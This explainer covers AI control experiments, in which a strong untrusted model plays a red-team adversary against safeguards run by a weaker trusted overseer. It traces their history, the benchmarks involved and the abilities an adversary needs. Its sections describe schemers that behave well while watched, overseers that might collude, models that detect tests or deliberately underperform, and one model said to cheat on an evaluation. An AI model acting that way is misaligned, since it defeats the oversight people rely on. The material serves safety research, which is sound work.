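# AI Control Experiments with a Strong Untrusted Model and a Weaker Trusted Model: When They Became Possible, What They Need and How Long Their Results Last

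## What is a two-model control experiment?

In AI safety research, a control experiment tests whether safeguards would hold if an AI model were trying to defeat them. Researchers have one model act as the adversary, run it inside the safeguards, and count how often it manages to do harm. Much of the literature calls these experiments "control evaluations". In the two-model version, the safeguards include a second, weaker model that helps oversee the stronger one. "Control" here is close to the engineering sense of the word and does not refer to the control group of a medical trial. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes control in the engineering sense as managing a running system so that it does what its operators want even when something disturbs it, and in a control experiment the disturbance comes from the system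 itself.

### The question behind the experiment

The question matters because companies now give AI models work in which a hostile model could do a lot of damage. *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives AI companies as the most immediate example. They already use agents (models that take actions on their own rather than only answering queries) in their research and development. A misbehaving agent there might use the company's computers for unapproved experiments or tamper with the training of later models.

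A company can guard against this through alignment, which means trying to make sure the model never attempts anything of the kind, or through control, which means arranging things so that an attempt would fail. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "control" in December 2023. The organization's short statement *AI Control* counts a model as controlled if it cannot cause damage "even if it is egregiously misaligned", that is, even if its aims are badly at odds with those of its developers. Control would be easy if a company could be sure its model was aligned, but as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, good enough safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control too.

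Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay published soon after the group's first paper, makes the fullest case for the approach. It focuses on scheming, in which a model deliberately chooses actions that improve its chances of eventually seizing power and hides that it is doing so. The essay bases its reasoning on corporate security. A company that takes security seriously cannot prove that every employee is loyal, so it assumes that some may be working for someone else and builds defences that would stop them. If developers treat models the same way, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail.

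The evidence on how likely current models are to have such aims is hard to interpret. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies covering eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence leans towards the risk but has serious gaps. They note that this is not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but even there they could not say whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing a pattern prompted by an artificial setup. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025. A developer who must decide this month whether to let a model edit its code cannot wait for researchers to resolve these questions. A control experiment helps because it assumes the model has hostile aims and tests what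 would happen next.

### The two teams

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, and a blue team as the group that defends the organisation's systems against it. In a control experiment, the red team likewise plays the adversary, and the blue team designs and runs the safeguards.

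In an ordinary security exercise people imitate other people, but in a control experiment the adversary is a model. The red team works on the model's behalf, looking for ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome and then trying to get it to carry them out.

Redwood Research deliberately gives the model human help that a real scheming model would not have, because this makes the test conservative. If the red team is at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model would be, then a failure by the red team implies that the model would have failed too. The group thinks people can meet this standard for the first models powerful enough to matter, though not for arbitrarily powerful ones, because people have several advantages. They know the safeguards in detail, can think for as long as they like, and can learn from a failure and try again, whereas a deployed model that fails once may give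 itself away.

This adversarial set-up separates control experiments from most other safety tests. According to *Control Evaluations*, a chapter in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, most safety evaluations allow for a system that errs or optimises for the wrong goal, but implicitly leave out one that actively works to get around its safeguards.

### The two models

The untrusted model is the stronger of the two, and the experimenters treat it as if it had harmful aims because it might. The trusted model is the weaker one, which they judge unlikely to work against its developers, usually because it is less capable. CSET adds that trusted models tend to be older, so researchers understand them better.

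Both labels depend on the date. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, and its aims are normally the ones in doubt. A year or two later, the same model may be well behind newer ones. A model generation is a set of models released around the same time with similar abilities, such as the GPT-4 class of 2023. Uuk and colleagues (2026) place the systems of mid-2025 one generation behind the frontier, but no authority decides where a generation ends.

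In the founding paper, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (December 2023), Greenblatt and colleagues paired GPT-4 as the untrusted model with GPT-3.5 as the trusted one on programming tasks. Redwood Research's essay gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that is not capable enough to be plausibly scheming, but researchers can still use such a model as the untrusted one because "untrusted" describes a role in the experiment. Doing so lets them learn how the test works before they need it. In a real deployment, "untrusted" is a judgement about the model itself.

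Organisations outside the founding group took some time to become interested in control. By CSET's account, none of the research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 dealt with it. After that, Google DeepMind made control a second line of defence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute invited funding proposals that could include it, and the US government's AI Action Plan called for work on "AI control systems". CSET's explainer is favourable to control and not quite independent, since one of its authors has worked on control research at Redwood.

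### Why the weaker model does the overseeing

The case for having a weaker model oversee a stronger one starts from the difficulty of finding out what any model's aims are. The arrangement seems backwards at first, because a stronger overseer would surely catch more, and in most human institutions the more experienced person checks the less experienced one.

A developer can't easily tell whether a model is scheming by watching how it behaves, because a scheming model would have every reason to behave well while watched. In *AI Control*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls this risk particularly thorny because schemers would try to sabotage efforts to discover it. Redwood Research concludes that, short of a fundamental breakthrough, developers can rule out scheming with confidence only by showing that the model lacks the ability to scheme. By default, the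 group would therefore treat a model as untrusted once it does well enough on suitable tests of ability.

Developers can therefore clear only fairly weak models this way. They most want to use their strongest model, but it is also the one they can least vouch for, and they would have the same doubts about an overseer of equal strength. If that overseer were also misaligned, the two models might collude, making the safeguard useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends weaker, trusted models as overseers for this reason. Researchers have also studied strong, untrusted overseers with precautions against collusion, so a weaker overseer is usual but not part of the definition.

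The drawback of relying on a weaker trusted model is that it will overlook things a stronger one would notice. CSET argues that the designers of safeguards can allow for honest mistakes, as long as they are confident that the trusted model is not pursuing aims of its own. Human reviewers can catch some of what the model misses, but their time is scarce, and a company that runs thousands of agents cannot have people read everything.

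Calling a model "trusted" therefore means that it is probably too weak to scheme, and implies little about whether its aims are good. Casper and Mindermann note that the alignment of overseeing models is itself unverified. Their agenda lists the monitoring of smarter, untrusted systems by people together with "relatively trusted weaker systems" among the open research problems. Redwood Research expects it to become harder to judge whether a model is too weak to scheme, because newer models are better at strategic reasoning and at noticing when someone is testing them.

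### What the experiment measures

A control experiment measures how often an untrusted model that is trying to cause harm succeeds despite the safeguards, and how much the safeguards reduce the useful work done. These two results have to be read together.

It is easy to maximize either safety or usefulness alone. A company that discards all the strong model's output and has the trusted model do all the work will suffer no harm from the strong model, but it will get only what the weaker model can do. A company that removes every safeguard keeps all the strong model's usefulness but has no protection. The experiment shows how much usefulness is lost for the safety gained with each safeguard between these extremes. CSET adds that safeguards also require skilled human reviewers' time and computing power for the overseeing models.

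Experimenters must also decide what counts as harm getting through. Redwood Research treats catching the model in the act as a success for the blue team, arguing that a developer is far more likely to shut the model down once it has clear evidence of serious misalignment. Under this scoring, the blue team fails only when the harm happens before anyone catches the model.

The harm figure is a conditional probability. The risk of a catastrophe from scheming is a product:

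P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model is scheming) × P(catastrophe, given that it is scheming and these safeguards are in place)

A control experiment provides evidence about the second factor but not the first, because the red team makes the model act with hostility. A model that does damage for the red team may have no inclination to do so otherwise, and one that fails may only have lacked the skill. This is what people in the field mean by saying that the experiments measure capability, not propensity. The finding applies to a particular set of safeguards used against a model of a particular strength.

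Redwood Research regards this as the method's main attraction, since nobody yet knows how to measure the first factor, whereas measuring what a model can do is difficult but familiar. Developers already run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something harmful. The group describes these as a special case of control evaluations in which the developer has no safeguards. Once a capability evaluation shows that a model can do the harmful thing, the developer needs to know whether it could still do so with safeguards in place.

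The second factor is also hard to estimate. Redwood Research suggests that if control evaluations put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models at under 1%, the real figure is probably about 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed something or misjudged what the model could do. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thought there was a one in ten chance that its model was scheming. The overall risk would then be between 0.5% and 2%, rather than the less than 0.1% implied by the raw result. With corrections that large, the figures are probably more reliable for comparing sets of safeguards than for estimating absolute risk.

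Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. A test of a model's intentions becomes nearly useless, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is not evidence of good intentions. A control experiment is less affected because it does not rely on the model behaving well. However, a model asked to play the adversary could still deliberately perform below its ability, making the safeguards look stronger than they are.

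Two claims about these experiments matter to anyone who plans, funds or relies on one. The first is that they were not possible until about 2023, when there was first a model able to play the adversary and a weaker one able to help oversee it. The second is that the value of a result depends on the gap in ability between the two models. Without a gap, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model, because the trusted one could do the same work. Redwood Research warns that too large a gap between trusted overseers and the most powerful models "will cause problems". If both claims are right, a result from one pair of models may be weak evidence about a pair with a much larger gap.

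## Why did such experiments wait until 2023?

A two-model control experiment needs a strong model that can do a task whose result somebody can check, a weaker model that can review that work better than chance, and access to both for researchers outside the companies that built them. Strong enough models appeared between 2021 and 2023, usable reviewers appeared around 2022, and from 2023 outside researchers could use a pair as good as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These dates are approximate. A determined group could have run some version of the experiment a year or two earlier, though it might not have learned much.

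### A strong model doing checkable work

Experimenters need to know whether the untrusted model has done its job, but they can't rely on the model's own report or pay an expert to read thousands of answers. Programming tasks suit these experiments because unit tests can check the result automatically, by running a program on a chosen input and comparing the output with the right answer. There is no comparable automatic check for essays and summaries.

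*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the benchmark behind most of the early scores. It has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. The model reads a short description of a function and must write it. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many contest problems.

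The main score, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs, counted the c correct ones and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs are wrong. They then averaged over the problems.

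They tested GPT-3 and Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores for the next two models.

| Model | Year | HumanEval, one attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex | 2021 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| Codex-S (extra training on correct functions) | 2021 | 37.7% | Chen and colleagues |
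| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 67.0% | OpenAI |

Every model in the table is now far behind the frontier. HumanEval was also an easy test. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student finishing an introductory programming course to solve more of it than Codex did. On APPS, a set of problems that mostly require a complete program, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems at the first attempt, 0.14% of the interview-level ones and 0.02% of the competition-level ones. Each extra step in a task's description also cut its success rate by a factor of two or three.

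GPT-4 was the first of these models to do reasonably well on harder exercises. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode, while GPT-3.5 solved 12. GPT-4 also solved 21 of 80 medium problems, compared with 8 for GPT-3.5, but only 3 of the 45 hard ones, of which GPT-3.5 solved none.

Scores depend on who measured them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gives GPT-4 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests, which average about ten per problem, and 76.2% on an expanded set that averages several hundred. It gives ChatGPT 73.2% on the original tests, which is higher than the 67% OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Differences of 20 points between papers are as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so neighbouring models can be compared fairly only by using scores from the same paper. Such differences are too small to explain the climb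 from 0% to 67%.

### A weaker model that can review the work

A weak reviewer can be useful if it does better than guessing. Chen and colleagues produced some early evidence on this in 2021. They trained a second model, Codex-D, to reverse Codex's task by reading a function and describing what it does. They graded its descriptions by hand and found that 20.3% were correct. They also used Codex-D to choose among several candidate programs, by checking how well each program accounted for the original description. This worked better than choosing at random, but less well than taking the program to which Codex had assigned the highest average probability.

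A reviewer that understands one function in five is of little use against an adversary. The best evidence of when better reviewers became available comes from June 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". Their realistic task was summarising text, and they did not test code review.

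For code, *DolphCoder* (2024) asked GPT-4 whether candidate programs would pass the HumanEval tests. GPT-4 was right 79.4% of the time, clearly better than the roughly 57% a judge would get by approving every program. But keeping only the programs it approved raised the share of correct ones from 56.6% to just 62.7%.

This is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-4 was the stronger model in the 2023 pair and GPT-3.5 had to do the reviewing. The mistakes in those programs were also accidental, whereas an adversary designs a flaw to get past review. Much more has been published on language models as judges since then, but in 2023 nobody could have been confident that GPT-3.5 would review well enough without trying it.

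### Access to both models

The oversight experiments of 2022 that used capable models took place inside the companies that had trained those models. Saunders and colleagues worked at OpenAI with OpenAI's models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

Before 2023, OpenAI already offered outsiders its Codex models through its API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model and receive its reply. From 2023, a university group could use GPT-4 in the same way, alongside its predecessor. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024), for example, compares the two models through the API, using a stable version of each, which lets another group repeat the experiment on the same pair.

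By the end of 2023, researchers could run the weaker model themselves instead of renting access to one. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a HumanEval score of 48.8% for Code Llama 34B, an open-weight model (one that anyone with the hardware can download and run). That was about the same as OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5. GPT-J, the best open-weight model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021, scored about 11%.

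### What oversight researchers used before 2023

Scalable oversight is research on how people or models can supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers in the field had wanted capable models to experiment on since at least 2018, and they used a series of substitutes in the meantime.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue over a question while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They wanted debates in ordinary language, but dialogue systems were not nearly good enough, and existing systems were mostly weaker than people. Since the debaters could not be expected to think better than the judge, they planned to let them know more, by showing them something the judge could not see.

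In the actual experiment, the debaters argued about a picture of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, which was hidden from the judge. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both named their digit at the start and then took turns revealing a pixel, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was hard on the honest debater, because the debate counted as a success only if that debater beat all nine possible wrong digits.

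Accuracy fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. A search procedure, rather than a language model or any other trained model, played both debaters. It tried 10,000 continuations for each move and had full access to the judge. The experiment showed that honesty can have an advantage in a game of this kind, but it involved no useful work that a safeguard could have protected or spoiled.

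Irving and colleagues also had people stand in for the machines. They built a website where two people argued to a judge about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. After some informal games, they reported that lying was extremely difficult. In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell argued for debate experiments with people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions another approach from those years, in which a person breaks a hard task into manageable pieces.

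*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) later reported a much more careful test with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a hard question about it using only the arguments and a few short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

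In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a kind of experiment that uses a real model on a task it already does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model, trying to get reliable work out of it without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. One of her examples was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical research than any clinician had read, along with a great deal of nonsense, and the experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get only the good advice out of it. When Bowman and colleagues took up the proposal in late 2022, they described it as still untested.

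Their own trial was a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of the chat model, which they knew made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes allowed per question. On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which scored at best 65.6% by itself. On QuALITY, they scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, which scored at best 66.9% by itself.

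The numbers come from four people per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers dropped one participant from each group for doing far better than the others without help, since the design requires people who lack the model's knowledge. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which people supervising a real system would not see. The model was unreliable, but it was not trying to mislead anyone.

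The closest forerunner of a control experiment is the work of Saunders and colleagues, because it included deliberate deception. They trained models to point out flaws in summaries, then had people write summaries with a subtle flaw and asked other people to review them. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they could see the model's criticisms, each figure give or take about five points. In a later control experiment, the misleading summaries would have been written by a model stronger than the one helping the reviewers, instead of by people.

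### Did the idea simply come late?

The models may have been good enough for some time before anyone thought of the experiment. A fair amount of earlier work supports this. In 2018, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to lie. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that a capable but misaligned model might write code that looks good "even on careful inspection" and still does harm. By mid-2022, Saunders and colleagues had measured how often reviewers caught a planted flaw. Someone could have combined these ideas before Redwood Research did in December 2023.

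*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found nothing on control in what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published up to July 2024. OpenAI, at least, had a suitable pair of models from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, so a shortage of models can't explain why it published nothing on control in the next sixteen months.

But earlier researchers did complain about their models at the time. Irving and colleagues used pixels because language was out of reach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, called for more experiments on debate, particularly on whether people could judge debaters who were better than they were at persuasion and deception. No system in 2018 could have served as such a debater. Four years later, Bowman and colleagues still listed the lack of systems that broadly exceed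 human abilities as an obstacle to empirical work.

These researchers, though, mostly wanted to get true answers out of a system with more knowledge than its supervisor, which is a different goal from control. Redwood Research framed the problem in a new way by asking how much damage a hostile system could do, and better models would not have led to that question automatically.

The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. The first control paper came only nine months after the release of GPT-4, which is not long for a research project. If models had been good enough for years, it would be odd for the idea to appear just after a much better model did. People are also more likely to think of testing an untrusted model's work once they have a model whose work they want to use, and safety research in general relied more on capable models from 2023. Inadequate models probably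 explain the delay before 2022, and the late arrival of the idea probably explains some of the delay after that.

### Would a pair from 2022 have done?

The obvious candidates for a 2022 experiment are GPT-3.5 as the untrusted model and Codex as the trusted one. They look surprisingly suitable on HumanEval, where their scores are 19.3 points apart, close to the 18.9 points between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The 19.3-point gap is rough because the two scores come from different papers. GPT-3.5 could also do much better than its single-attempt score. OpenAI lists 65.8% for GPT-3.5 with CodeT, a method for picking the best of several candidate programs, which is almost equal to GPT-4's 67.0% without such help.

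The experiment was therefore possible in 2022, but its results would have been less informative. A pair needs tasks that are easy enough for the stronger model and hard enough to separate it from the weaker one. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, states that the difference from GPT-3.5 can be subtle in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. With GPT-3.5 as the stronger model, there were few complex tasks to choose from, since it failed 72 of the 80 medium Leetcode problems. GPT-4 more than doubled the range of usable tasks in 2023, though it was still narrow.

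A weak adversary also makes safeguards look better than they are. GPT-3.5 failed about half of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt, and a working program that hides a flaw is harder to write than one that only has to work. If the red team had failed most of the time, the experimenters would have had trouble telling whether the safeguards had stopped the model or the model had been too weak to succeed even without them.

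With the models of 2021, the experiment also fails to measure usefulness properly. Given 1,000 interview-level problems from APPS and one attempt at each, Codex would have solved one or two. A company could have discarded everything Codex wrote and lost almost no useful work, so there would have been no trade-off between safety and usefulness to measure. In 2020, a programming version of the experiment was impossible with GPT-3, which scored 0% even on writing simple functions.

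### Could people or small models have served?

People could have played the adversary in any year, as they did for Saunders and colleagues. An organisation can test whether its code review catches sabotage by asking an employee to attempt some. That is a reasonable test, but it measures what a person can get past the review. A developer wants to know what its model can get past it, and the model may fail in different places than a person would.

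In the debate experiment of Michael and colleagues, the results with human debaters did not predict the results with GPT-4. Human judges did ten points better with debate than with a single adviser when people did the arguing, but there was no difference when GPT-4 did it.

Small models are real models, but they can do too little. They are useful for checking that a set-up makes sense, as in the digit experiment, but they can't show how well review works on realistic tasks, because the ability to review comes with scale. When Saunders and colleagues let models revise their own summaries in response to criticism, the larger models' summaries improved, while the small models' summaries improved little or not at all.

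Even GPT-4, which was strong enough in 2023 to play the adversary in a programming task, may have been too weak to play one in a debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that it may not yet have matched people at arguing and deceiving, though they add that better prompting might have improved its performance.

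## What must a model be able to do to play the adversary?

The model that plays the adversary must do ordinary work that a company would want while pursuing the harmful aim the red team has given it. It must therefore be good at the ordinary task, follow a long brief, keep to an assigned role and reason about what another party knows, all over many steps. It also must not refuse the role, which depends more on its training than on its ability.

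General benchmarks offer plenty of evidence on programming and long tasks, but much less on keeping to a role or reasoning about other parties.

### What happens when the adversary is weak

Simple arithmetic shows how much a weak adversary, such as GPT-3.5 would have been in 2022, can distort a result. For harm to get through in a given run, three things have to happen, so

observed failure rate = P(does the task) × P(pursues the assigned aim) × P(overseer misses it)

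"Failure" here means the safeguards fail. The second probability covers only runs in which the model does the ordinary task, and the third covers only runs in which it also pursues the aim.

Suppose the overseer misses half of all attempts. A weak adversary does the task in 5% of runs and pursues the aim in 40% of those, so the observed failure rate is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 1%. A strong adversary does the task in 80% of runs and pursues the aim in 90% of those, so the rate is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 36%. The overseer is equally good in both experiments, and the first rate is lower because the adversary is weaker. A developer who saw only the first result might wrongly think the overseer caught nearly everything.

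The error can even reverse a comparison between two overseers, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Adversary | Does the task | Pursues the aim | Overseer misses it | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |
| Weak | 5% | 40% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 5% | 3.6% |

One overseer can look better than another because it was tested against a weaker adversary.

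Experimenters can correct for this by also running the adversary with no overseer, which measures the first two factors together. The weak adversary would get as far as an attempt in 2% of runs and the strong one in 72%. Dividing the observed failure rates by these figures gives 50% for both adversaries. But 100 runs with the weak adversary produce only about two attempts for the overseer to judge, so the experimenters would need 3,600 runs to get the 72 attempts that the strong one produces in 100.

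The correction also assumes that the overseer would miss the same share of both models' attempts. A more capable model's attempts are probably harder to spot, so a miss rate measured against a weak adversary is likely too low for a strong one.

### The ordinary task and the brief

Programming is the ability with the clearest record. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and the model has to fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. That is much closer to a programmer's job than writing single functions, as in HumanEval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years.

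Agents do less well on the work of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a red team gave its adversary that kind of coding task, it would learn nothing about the overseer from three quarters of its runs.

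The best adversary for one task may not be the best for another. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, so a red team planning a programming experiment would have had reason to prefer it. A high general score also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

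The adversary also has to follow a brief that describes the setting, the ordinary task, the aim and any conditions. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, tests a similar ability, since each assignment comes with detailed instructions and the finished work must meet every requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also says the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a separate test of financial analysis. An adversary needs this consistency because a model that follows its brief only occasionally yields few useful runs.

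Models still do badly when they have to find the relevant information themselves. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, puts them in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. One finance assignment involves about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a secondary source, reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A red team can avoid much of this difficulty by putting everything the adversary needs in the brief.

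### The role and the other party

The evidence on whether models keep to an assigned role is mostly indirect. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that newer models are better at staying within an assignment, though OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models.

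GPT-6 Astra was respecting limits that its developer wanted it to respect. An adversary needs a somewhat different ability, because it has to stick to an aim that its training discourages. A model could get better at respecting limits while getting worse at sticking to such an aim.

Small lapses add up over a long task. Suppose a run has 50 steps, one lapse spoils it, and lapses are independent. A model that stays in its role at 98.2% of steps will then do so throughout only 40% of its runs, while a model that stays in its role at 99.8% of steps will do so throughout 90%. The weak and strong adversaries pursued the aim in 40% and 90% of runs, so a difference of only 1.6 percentage points per step could account for the whole gap between them.

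The adversary also has to judge what the overseer can see and what it will conclude. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether a child can reason about another person's false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, includes a Sally-Anne task in a set of questions that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this task than earlier models.

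This is weak evidence, because Sally is a much simpler character than a model reviewing code. Doubts about GPT-4 as a debater in 2023 also show that a model can be good at programming before it is good at persuading or misleading anyone. Small improvements may also make no difference in such a role until a model reaches some minimum level of general ability.

### Working over many steps

The best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

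To estimate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

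METR's January 2026 table gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and Anthropic quotes METR's estimate for it as "at least" 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
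| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) | Anthropic, Metavert |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. An adversary needs all of these to sustain a plan.

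METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The current set had 228 tasks when METR introduced it in January (METR, 2026), and 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Metavert counts only five that take 16 hours or more. The estimate of "at least 16" hours for Claude Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because its interval starts at 8.5 hours.

Errors in the human completion times add to the doubt. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A 30% reduction would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight.

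Equal ratios between horizons do not mean equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the step from GPT-4 to o1 lies in the 2-to-30-minute range, so the ratio between their horizons probably exaggerates the difference in their ability.

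Readings are scarcer after May. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert describes this as a case of the model cheating. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

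Several critics think the headline figures are misleading. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and not a measure of reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's older set of tasks is 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80%. A logistic curve through those two points gives success rates of about 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. To match the 80% success rate of the strong adversary in the example, a red team would have to choose tasks of under half an hour.

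The red team could also select tasks one by one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a few trial runs, the red team can keep only the tasks its adversary always completes, which raises the first factor close to 100%. The experiment would then cover a narrower range of work.

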